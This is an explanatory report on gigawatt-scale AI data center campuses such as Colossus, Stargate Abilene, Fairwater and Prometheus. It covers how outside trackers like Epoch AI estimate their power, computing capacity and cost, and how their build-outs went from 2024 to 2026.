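# Gigawatt-scale AI data centers: Colossus, Stargate, Fairwater, Prometheus and Hyperion, 2024–2026

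## What a gigawatt campus is and how outsiders measure one

A gigawatt-scale AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of several, that houses computers for training and running AI models and has an electrical capacity of around 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt (GW). The city of San Diego draws a little less than that on average. In late November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such sites, estimated that three campuses had more than 800 MW of capacity for their computing equipment alone. One is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that resulted when Elon Musk's AI firm xAI joined SpaceX. Another is the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses. The third is Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that belong to Oracle. Meta (with Prometheus and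 Hyperion) and Microsoft (with its Fairwater sites) are building at a similar scale. As recently as mid-2024, the leading sites had the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

Owners rarely publish how many chips a site holds, and when they give a power figure, they often don't say which kind of power they mean. Most figures therefore come from outsiders who count cooling machines in satellite images and read permit files. Epoch AI publishes its data and formulas for free. SemiAnalysis, a research firm specializing in chips and data centers, sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to companies and investors.

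### From chip to campus

Every estimate starts from the AI chip, most often a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia. The chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the servers sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard rack of its Blackwell generation, holds 72 GPUs connected by links fast enough for them to work as one very large processor.

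A site's power can be measured at three levels, and mixing them causes much confusion. Server power is the capacity that the AI servers need, including their chips. IT power adds storage and the network between the racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 1.14 times server power, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, losses in power conversion, and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power divided by IT power, both at full capacity. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

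The PUE that companies advertise is a different number, because it averages energy use over a period that includes cool nights, while a site needs enough capacity for the hottest afternoon. Google's averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The advertised ratio can also be misleading. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching from air to liquid cooling can raise the PUE while total consumption falls, because the fans inside a server count as IT load.

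Computing capacity needs a unit of its own, since newer chips do more work per watt. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1.979×10^15

The divisor is the rated speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that large sites mainly used in 2024. Nvidia rates a GB200 rack at 720×10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 10×10^15 per GPU. That rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Frontier training runs mostly don't use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the rating, which makes each GPU equal to about 2.53 H100e. The unit measures theoretical peak speed and suits training better than inference, which means running finished models for users. Inference may use 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia rates the same rack twice as fast, and H100e doesn't reflect that difference.

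The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, and Abilene at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, had about a quarter more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity.

Abilene is a gigawatt campus by facility power, at about 1.18 GW, but not by IT power. Epoch AI uses facility power to measure how quickly companies reach a gigawatt, and also used it for the headline figures when it launched its database in November 2025. Its current rankings use IT power, so a site may appear to shrink by a quarter between a 2025 figure and a 2026 one even though the site itself hasn't changed. All of these figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

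### Where the heat goes

Nearly all the power that enters a server leaves it as heat, which makes a campus measurable from above. Data centers that do other work commonly use about 10 kilowatts per rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and fans can remove that heat. A GB200 rack needs 120 kilowatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt, or about 20,000 cubic feet per minute for one GB200 rack. The fast links between the rack's 72 GPUs depend on short distances, so engineers bring liquid to the chips rather than spread them over more racks. Coolant runs through metal plates on top of the processors and carries the heat to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's water loop.

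Large machines then move the heat outdoors. An indoor chiller, essentially a giant refrigerator, can be paired with an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporating water carries the heat away. This is efficient but uses a lot of water. An air-cooled chiller does both jobs in one long box with rows of fans on top, and loses no water. A dry cooler has the fans and coils but no refrigerator, so it uses less electricity but cannot cool the water below the outside air temperature.

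Electricity for cooling accounts for most of the gap between IT power and facility power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite an air-cooled chiller from a manufacturer's catalog that uses 500 kW to remove up to 2 MW of heat when it is 35°C outside. A building cooled only by such chillers would need cooling power equal to a quarter of its heat load. If cooling makes up 60 to 80 percent of all overhead, which is their rule of thumb, the peak PUE would be between 1.31 and 1.42. Epoch AI's default of 1.4 looks reasonable for this kind of site, if a little high.

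### How Epoch AI arrives at a number

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media, but it sometimes finds one by accident. While its analysts were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. If a report names only a county, they search satellite images for large patches of cleared ground. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized Amazon's buildings because they looked like known Amazon buildings in Indiana.

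A data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so the analysts look for three things together: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were closed. To count the fans on a chiller, the analysts need commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. The institute also uses video and thermal images from drones to tell whether a building is running.

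Permit files contain much of the information missing from images. Backup diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. If the generators are sized to power the whole site, their total capacity gives an estimate of the facility's power. But the largest AI campuses increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak power, and in those cases this method underestimates it.

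Company statements come last, and they need checking against the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and it seems the steel was still nearing completion in August.

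With this evidence in hand, Epoch AI applies one of two models. The first works from cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity per unit comes from a regression on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which uses visible features, such as the number and diameter of a machine's fans, to predict how much heat it can remove. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat the equipment also removes from power supplies and lights. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

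The second model works from chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts this method more but can seldom use it, because chip counts are hard to get. It usually works backward from IT power to a likely number of chips, and infers the type of chip from what the owner had acquired a quarter earlier. The resulting H100e figure is therefore not independent evidence about the site, since it includes any error in the power estimate and may also reflect a wrong guess about the chip.

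Cost is also estimated from power, at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks ("compute") and $12 billion is for land, buildings and electrical and cooling plant ("construction"). These figures are rough because the same rate is used regardless of chip, date or local labor prices. In November 2025 Epoch AI used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 to convert to IT power gives $38.6 billion, so the lower figure probably reflects the switch from server power to IT power rather than cheaper data centers.

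### One building at Abilene

Abilene is a good example because the companies there have disclosed an unusual amount. Crusoe (2025), the developer of the campus, announced eight buildings, each with room for up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks per building, which would need 6 GW at 120 kW each. Crusoe must have meant GPUs, which is how Epoch AI generally reads such phrases. Epoch AI's records list 100,800 chips for what appears to be a pair of buildings. That is 50,400 per building, enough to fill exactly 700 racks of 72 GPUs each.

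At 2.53 H100e per chip, one building comes to about 127,000 H100e. Crusoe puts IT power at 103 MW per building, which falls between two other estimates. The chip formula gives 96 MW, because 700 racks at 120 kW need 84 MW of server power, which is then multiplied by 1.14. The second estimate uses SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX reported about 210 MW for 110,000 chips of the same type, a ratio that would put the Abilene building at 110 MW.

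Epoch AI had six sources for facility power, with estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW, which implies a peak PUE of 1.43, though its timeline uses 144 MW. The cost model gives $3.9 billion.

| | One building | Times eight | Site total as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW (Epoch AI) |
| Facility power | 147 MW | 1.18 GW | 1.2 GW (Crusoe) |
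| Computing capacity | 127,000 H100e | 1.02 million H100e | 1.02 million H100e (Epoch AI) |
| Capital cost | $3.9 billion | $31 billion | $31.2 billion (Epoch AI) |

Where the last column comes from Epoch AI, the match shows only that the institute applied the same figures eight times. Crusoe's 1.2 GW figure is independent evidence, and so is a statement from Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive who told investors on September 10, 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW per building.

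The evidence for the remaining two buildings is weaker. Epoch AI counts them as operational from November 1, 2026, but its latest high-resolution image dates from July, when fit-out was still under way, and Oracle had given no date for them. The analysts estimated the date by comparison with building 3. In March, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September. They expected building 3 to take seven months from that point, so they allowed seven months for building 8 too. They have since moved the start of building 3 to late May, which makes eight months, and the same reasoning would now put building 8 in late November. The difference is small, but a quarter of Abilene's "current" capacity depended on an inferred date when Epoch AI published it, and readers couldn't tell that from the headline figure of 824 MW. In its work on construction speed, Epoch AI assumes by default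 that a building starts up 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

### How wrong the estimates can be

There is less evidence for most sites than for Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW therefore probably has a true capacity between about 710 and 1,400 MW. A 10 percent gap between two campuses in a ranking means little unless both figures come from disclosures.

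The cooling model is the main source of this uncertainty. Based on product specifications alone, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Actual errors have been smaller. In the two cases where the analysts obtained a true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and elsewhere its results fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But they had tuned the model on those same reference values, so the agreement somewhat overstates its accuracy. A Federation of American Scientists study, whose author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, reports that the cooling equipment at the first Colossus site implied anywhere from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

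Misidentifying cooling equipment can distort a power estimate more than a poor regression can. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook rows of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. A similar error of 30 or 40 percent might go unnoticed. The cooling model also does not cover buildings without visible cooling units. Amazon's standard design has no obvious units outside, though it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it draws in outside air through louvers and expels it through the roof. Analysts have to use other evidence to estimate the power of such buildings.

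Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. They are still right about the number and type of chips, since no image shows them. Images also cannot show who is using a site, and AI developers often keep their rental deals secret.

The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. It is skewed toward the United States and toward large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Its 99 sites together had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power in late November. These sums are best read as minimums for the world total.

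### SemiAnalysis and the gap between trackers

SemiAnalysis has far broader coverage, with more than 5,000 facilities and over 200 companies. Its main measure is critical IT power, the industry's term for the capacity available to computing equipment. The firm describes its evidence in general terms: property records, permits, satellite images, data on power use, and documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. It follows each site through five stages, from land purchase to a live computing load, and then compares the power available with the power that shipments of AI chips will require. This comparison is in principle a strong check, because chips that a company has bought must eventually go somewhere. Epoch AI does not publish such a comparison site by site.

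Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, add that the firm reviews every site dozens of times a year, uses an image-recognition model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite pictures, and leaves improbable projects out of its timelines. They also report that its forecast for the capacity North American hyperscalers would build themselves by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1 percent in six months, which shows that the forecast was stable but not that it was accurate.

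Most of SemiAnalysis's figures are available only to paying clients. These include capacity by site and quarter, the customer for each megawatt, the split between training and inference at OpenAI and Anthropic, a record of promised and delivered capacity, and forecasts to 2032. They come in an Excel workbook that is not included in a newsletter subscription. SemiAnalysis publishes samples and cites predictions it got right, but its public description gives no equivalent of Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, so outsiders can check individual claims but not the model.

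The two trackers can disagree without either having made a mistake. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) warns in a chart note that a data center's GPUs become operational later than the data center itself. A figure for finished buildings will therefore run ahead of one for working chips, and Epoch AI generally tries to date the latter. Companies also differ in when they call a site operational, with some doing so once it can draw power and others waiting until the first cluster is online.

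The first cluster at Colossus 2 is a rare case where both methods have been applied to the same cluster. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025, estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September and also arrived at 200 MW. Both estimates were close to the figures SpaceX's filing later gave, 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", though both groups had Musk's posts about the site to draw on. Epoch AI takes SpaceX's phrase to mean server power and lists the cluster at 239 MW of IT power. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE, the facility power would be about 335 MW. Figures of 200, 210, 239 and 335 MW are therefore all defensible for the same 110,000 chips.

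## 2024 to autumn 2025: Colossus 1 and the plans for gigawatt sites

In mid-2024, the largest AI data centers held about 100,000 H100s and needed roughly 140 MW of IT power. Clusters that large were hard to fit into existing buildings. Meta (2025) reports that its data center buildings typically had power in the low tens of megawatts. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power in one building. To build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s, it had to empty five working data centers.

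xAI started from much less. It had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on only 8,000 GPUs, and the quotes it received for a new data center were 18 to 24 months, according to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'*.

### Colossus 1: a factory and rented machines

xAI took over a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis instead. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s had come online there over the weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. Counting back gives a start in early May. Satellite images roughly agree, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to April 24. They also rule out an even faster build, which Fortune's statement that xAI chose the site only in June would imply.

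The existing shell saved at least 14 months compared with the quotes. That figure can be checked against Abilene, where land clearing began five weeks after the first work in Memphis and the first building, with 103 MW of IT power, took 16 months to become fully operational.

The factory came with 15 MW of power, about a tenth of what 100,000 H100s need, so xAI rented gas turbines. According to Pallone (2026), a congressman who wrote to Musk about the site, it had at least 16 turbines by June 12, 2024, with 105 MW of capacity and no air permits. The missing permits led to a long dispute. With the turbines, xAI did not have to wait for the local utility, which must by law study whether each large request would endanger supply to other customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the utility was still working on xAI's initial requests in January 2025, and Epoch AI did not see a second substation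 close to connection until March. The turbines therefore saved xAI about half a year.

The turbines counted in June and the factory's original supply add up to 120 MW, less than the 139 MW that Epoch AI estimates for the computing equipment without cooling. Either more power arrived over the summer, or "online" in September 2024 did not yet mean that xAI could run all the chips at full load.

xAI leased what Musk described as a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. This meant it didn't have to wait for a permanent cooling plant, but it still had to build one later. In September 2025 xAI was removing air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that usable computing capacity was about a quarter lower until November.

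The racks suited a building that had never been a data center. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, describes them from a tour that their maker, Supermicro, paid for and Musk's team approved. Each rack held 64 H100s in eight servers, with its own pumps and heat exchanger. Liquid cooled the processors, and a radiator in the rear door cooled the air that the remaining fans blew through it. Because the racks added almost no heat to the room, xAI did not have to install large air handlers. Four halls held about 25,000 GPUs each.

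During the project, xAI's engineers discovered that the site's power draw jumped and dropped within milliseconds, because the thousands of GPUs in a training run compute together and then pause together to exchange results. These swings strained the equipment, and Tesla's Megapack batteries absorbed them. The batteries mainly made the site more reliable. Because they only store energy, they cannot replace a grid connection.

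Ethernet, the same basic technology used in office networks, connected the GPUs, with a 400-gigabit-per-second link for each one. On ordinary Ethernet, many large data flows collide on the same cables and have to wait. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the network, reported that its version sustained 95 percent of the possible data rate, against 60 percent for standard Ethernet. NVIDIA was comparing its own product, but an advantage over standard Ethernet is plausible. The network affected how much work the chips did after construction more than how long construction took. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, though NVIDIA did not specify how many racks were in place by then.

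xAI then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs. By its own count this took another 92 days, which would mean early December 2024 if the clock started when the first half was finished. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to February 17, 2025, or 168 days after the first announcement. That was the day xAI talked publicly about the larger cluster, so the chips may have been running earlier. With 30,000 newer Blackwell chips added in July 2025, the site reached its present size of 340 MW. Anthropic has rented all of it since 2026.

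Most of the evidence on how far this changed what rivals thought possible comes from SemiAnalysis. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) write that xAI's speed inspired Meta's decision to put GPUs in tents. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues added that xAI had built 200 MW at Colossus 2 in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to build the same capacity at Abilene. The comparison somewhat favors xAI, because Colossus 2 also began with a purchased warehouse, while Abilene began with bare land. The Memphis build showed that a company could have a leading cluster within months if it already had a building and was willing to rent everything else, but not that anyone could build a new campus that fast.

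### Stargate: the announced company and the working arrangement

OpenAI chose to build on undeveloped land with other companies' money. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The first shareholders would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Emirati state fund. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Oracle, NVIDIA and OpenAI would build and run the computers, all for OpenAI's use.

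The written announcement gave no power figure. Six months later, in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), OpenAI restated its January pledge as $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. It did not specify whether the 10 GW was IT or facility power.

Abilene, the flagship site, fits this plan only loosely. Land clearing began there almost eight months before the announcement. Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle buys and owns the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* doesn't list SoftBank as a partner, but it also lists the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and Lancium, which owns the wider campus. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* concluded that the Oracle sites were apparently going ahead outside the joint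 venture.

Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, based on Epoch AI's rates. At Abilene, Oracle pays for them up front and OpenAI pays Oracle over several years, which lets OpenAI use far more hardware than it could buy outright. This leaves Oracle with a risk, because if OpenAI's revenue falls short, Oracle still owns the chips and has to find another customer for them.

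By July 2025 OpenAI was also using the name Stargate more broadly, for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". This covered the Stargate company, a partnership with the cloud company CoreWeave, and foreign investment in American infrastructure, so data center capacity could now count toward Stargate regardless of who owned it.

The July agreement with Oracle was for 4.5 GW of additional capacity. OpenAI said this and Abilene brought its capacity under development to over 5 GW, enough for more than 2 million chips. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. In September, OpenAI (2025) valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. Both figures could be right if they cover different periods or services, but OpenAI did not reconcile them.

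On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more locations, chosen from over 300 proposals:

- Oracle's three sites were in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a place in the Midwest that turned out to be Port Washington, Wisconsin. With a possible 600 MW extension near Abilene, OpenAI expected over 5.5 GW from them.
- SoftBank's two were in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, and could grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months. SoftBank will own the hardware at both, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), so these sites are closer to the January plan.

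OpenAI put total planned capacity at "nearly 7 gigawatts," including Abilene and the CoreWeave projects. But the two groups of sites already come to 7 GW before counting Abilene's 1.2 GW. The site figures are probably maximums, while the total is a plan, so adding up the site figures would not give a reliable total for planned capacity.

OpenAI also expected to "secure" sites and contracts for the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. At Abilene that month, only one building was running, with a capacity of 103 MW. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts* (2025) noted reports in July that Stargate was scaling back its near-term plans, and SoftBank's finance chief acknowledged difficulties in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025).

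### Fairwater: one design for several sites

Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing before Stargate, developed a reusable building design. It presented the first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025, and said identical ones were under construction elsewhere. The second, near Atlanta, began operating in October.

According to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, the company planned to open the first site in early 2026 and invest $3.3 billion in it, plus another $4 billion in a second data center of similar size. Those sums can hardly include the chips, since Microsoft planned for "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs and Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 1 with its first 100,000 H100s at $5.3 billion.

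Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) specifies about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row, so a row holds roughly ten racks, or 700 GPUs. The GPU building has two floors, which is unusual for a data center. Engineers can connect each rack to racks on the other floor as well as to its neighbors, which shortens the cables. The second floor also made the building harder to design, because it has to carry the weight of the racks and the coolant pipes have to reach it.

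**Cooling and water.** The warm water travels in a closed loop to long "fins" on either side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, help cool it. None of the water evaporates. Microsoft compares the initial fill at Atlanta to the yearly water use of 20 homes, and expects the water to last at least six years. In Wisconsin, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), the loop serves over 90 percent of capacity. Outside air cools the rest, with water added on the hottest days, and Microsoft expects the site to use about as much water in a year as a typical restaurant. Saving water this way uses some extra electricity.

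The GPUs at Atlanta have no backup generators or battery-backed supply. Microsoft picked a location where it expects grid power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. An interrupted training run can restart from its last saved state, so an outage means repeating some work, whereas it would take an ordinary website offline. Microsoft smooths power swings like those xAI had in Memphis with energy storage, power limits enforced by the GPUs, and software that adds filler work during lulls.

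**The network inside a site.** Data in a large cluster passes through layers of switches, and each layer adds delay and cost. Colossus 1 has three layers. Fairwater has two, with an 800-gigabit link for every GPU, which Microsoft calls a "flat" network. But two layers normally connect few machines. Half the ports on each lower switch go to GPUs and half to the upper layer, so a network of switches with k ports each can connect at most k²/2 GPUs at full speed, or 2,048 GPUs with 64-port switches.

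Microsoft has not published its exact layout. One known solution is to split every 800-gigabit port into eight 100-gigabit ports. This gives a 64-port switch 512 ports and raises the limit to 131,072 GPUs, each of which spreads its traffic over eight parallel paths. To connect several hundred thousand GPUs, Microsoft would need to use larger switches or let some GPUs share capacity.

**The network between sites.** Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft accepted the distance because no one location had enough land and power, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal between the sites takes at least 5.6 milliseconds one way and 11 milliseconds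 for the round trip. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross 100 meters of cable inside a building.

In training, each GPU processes its own slice of the data, and then all of them combine their results and update the model together. A slow connection anywhere leaves the other GPUs idle. How much the distance slows training depends on how often the sites must wait for each other. Suppose a step takes ten seconds. If the sites exchange results once per step, the 11-millisecond delay adds only 0.1 percent. If they had to wait for each other at every layer of a 100-layer model, once on the way forward and once on the way back, the delay would add 2.2 seconds, or more than a fifth.

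It therefore makes sense to keep frequent exchanges within a rack or a site and send only combined results between states. Microsoft's design allows this by letting customers assign different traffic to the rack links, the site network or the long-distance network.

The volume of data is the other constraint. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the combined results total 2 terabytes, so sending them in one second requires 16 terabits per second. That is as much as 20 GPUs can send at once inside Fairwater, and it is a lot for a long-distance line but feasible. Microsoft uses fiber reserved for AI traffic, so that other users cannot cause congestion, and makes the routes as direct as possible. It added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year.

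Microsoft called the result the first AI "superfactory", and Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said nobody else had yet reached the scale at which training across regions becomes necessary. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had already described Google as the master of training across several data centers. In November 2025, a training run across the two Fairwater sites was still only planned, because the Wisconsin site was not due to open until 2026.

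### Prometheus and Hyperion: tents first

Meta had the money and the sites, but its AI models had fallen behind. Patel and colleagues describe the training run for its largest Llama 4 model as a failure and argue that Meta had lost its lead in openly released models to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Converge Digest's *Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion Superclusters Aim for Multi-Gigawatts* (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in July 2025 to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on computing. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, would come online in 2026 with about 1 GW, followed by Hyperion in Louisiana.

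Meta's older buildings could not hold Prometheus alone. A group of five or more buildings supplies only a small fraction of a gigawatt, and the buildings have no liquid cooling. To install 72 Blackwell GPUs there, Meta needs six racks, two for computers and four for equipment that cools the liquid with air. So Meta spread the cluster over existing buildings, rented space nearby and weatherproof tents, and began adapting its software to run training across them.

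The tents are light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. They draw on substations that Meta already had and have no diesel generators. Patel and colleagues think Meta may have to shut down some of the work on the hottest summer days. This was a reasonable trade for a company trying to catch up, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a year of waiting for a permanent building can cost more than occasional interruptions. Quartz reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the tents to Business Insider but stressed that they would house only part of the cluster.

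Meta's Hyperion, by contrast, is a permanent campus. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the start of land clearing to December 2024, seven months before Zuckerberg's announcement. Patel and colleagues expected a 2 GW cluster, with over 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2027. But in September 2025 Meta said the first capacity would be available from 2028 and the site could grow to 5 GW.

### Four routes to capacity

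| | Colossus 1: reused shell | Abilene: leased campus | Fairwater: standard design | Prometheus: tents and older buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds and uses it | xAI, for itself | Crusoe builds, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI rents | Microsoft, for OpenAI and its own products | Meta, for itself, partly in rented space |
| First large capacity | September 2024, after about 4 months | September 2025, after 16 months | Atlanta in October 2025; Wisconsin planned for early 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
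| Main advantage | No wait for a new building or the grid | OpenAI needs far less capital up front | Same design at every site; very little water | No wait for a permanent building |
| Main drawback | Temporary power and cooling to replace later | Depends on several companies' finances | Needs a very reliable grid where backup is absent | Less durable; may have to pause in hot weather |

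## Late 2025 to December 2026: what was built and what held it back

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. Three reached that level two to four months later than forecast, and the other two had not reached it by the end of November 2026.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Outcome | Latest IT power | Latest facility power | Computing capacity |
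|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW (October 2026) | 1.24 GW | 818,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1,246 MW (late November 2026) | 1.74 GW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached | 636 MW (June 2026) | 0.76 GW | 769,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached | 676 MW (late November 2026) | 0.81 GW | 770,000 H100e |
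| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW (November 2026) | 1.18 GW | 1,019,000 H100e |

The figures for IT power and computing capacity are Epoch AI's for late November. Facility power is IT power times the default peak PUE (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for SpaceXAI), except at Abilene, where better evidence is available. The choice of PUE doesn't change the outcomes. Even at 1.4, Prometheus would have 0.95 GW of facility power and Fairwater Atlanta 0.89 GW, both below 1 GW.

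Epoch AI forecast that all five sites would pass 1 GW by the end of July 2026, but only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had done so by then. The shortfall in total capacity was smaller, with about 4.2 GW of facility power across the five sites compared with the forecast's implied minimum of 5 GW. Epoch AI also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents, which was nearly right.

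Fairwater Atlanta probably missed because Epoch AI had overestimated its size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site's IT power at 321 MW in October 2025 and 636 MW in June 2026, and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

New Carlisle was late because five buildings were not ready. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that some of their backup generators still looked incomplete in February 2026. The buildings started up in late March, raising the site's IT power from 626 to 910 MW. By these estimates, New Carlisle was the first gigawatt data center, passing 1 GW of facility power about three months before Colossus 2 and 1 GW of IT power about a month before it. SemiAnalysis had given Colossus 2 that title in advance, and the estimates' error range is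 wide enough that the order could easily have been reversed.

The delay at Abilene most likely came from unfinished work inside the buildings, which satellite images don't show, rather than from a lack of power. The on-site gas plant and buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026. But on April 22 Oracle still reported only 200 MW in operation, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI dates the start of operations at the next two to late May.

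### Colossus 2: from 239 to 1,246 MW

Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 chips running in October 2025. In January 2026 Musk presented the site as the first AI facility to use a gigawatt, with 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. As 3dtested reported, Epoch AI replied on January 19 that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run that many GPUs at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

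SpaceX's stock-market filing later supported Epoch AI's account. The filing lists a second cluster of 110,000 chips and then at least 220,000 more, which Epoch AI dates to April and June respectively. That puts the total at about 440,000 chips in June, still fewer than Musk had claimed for January. In January the site probably had 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW of facility power.

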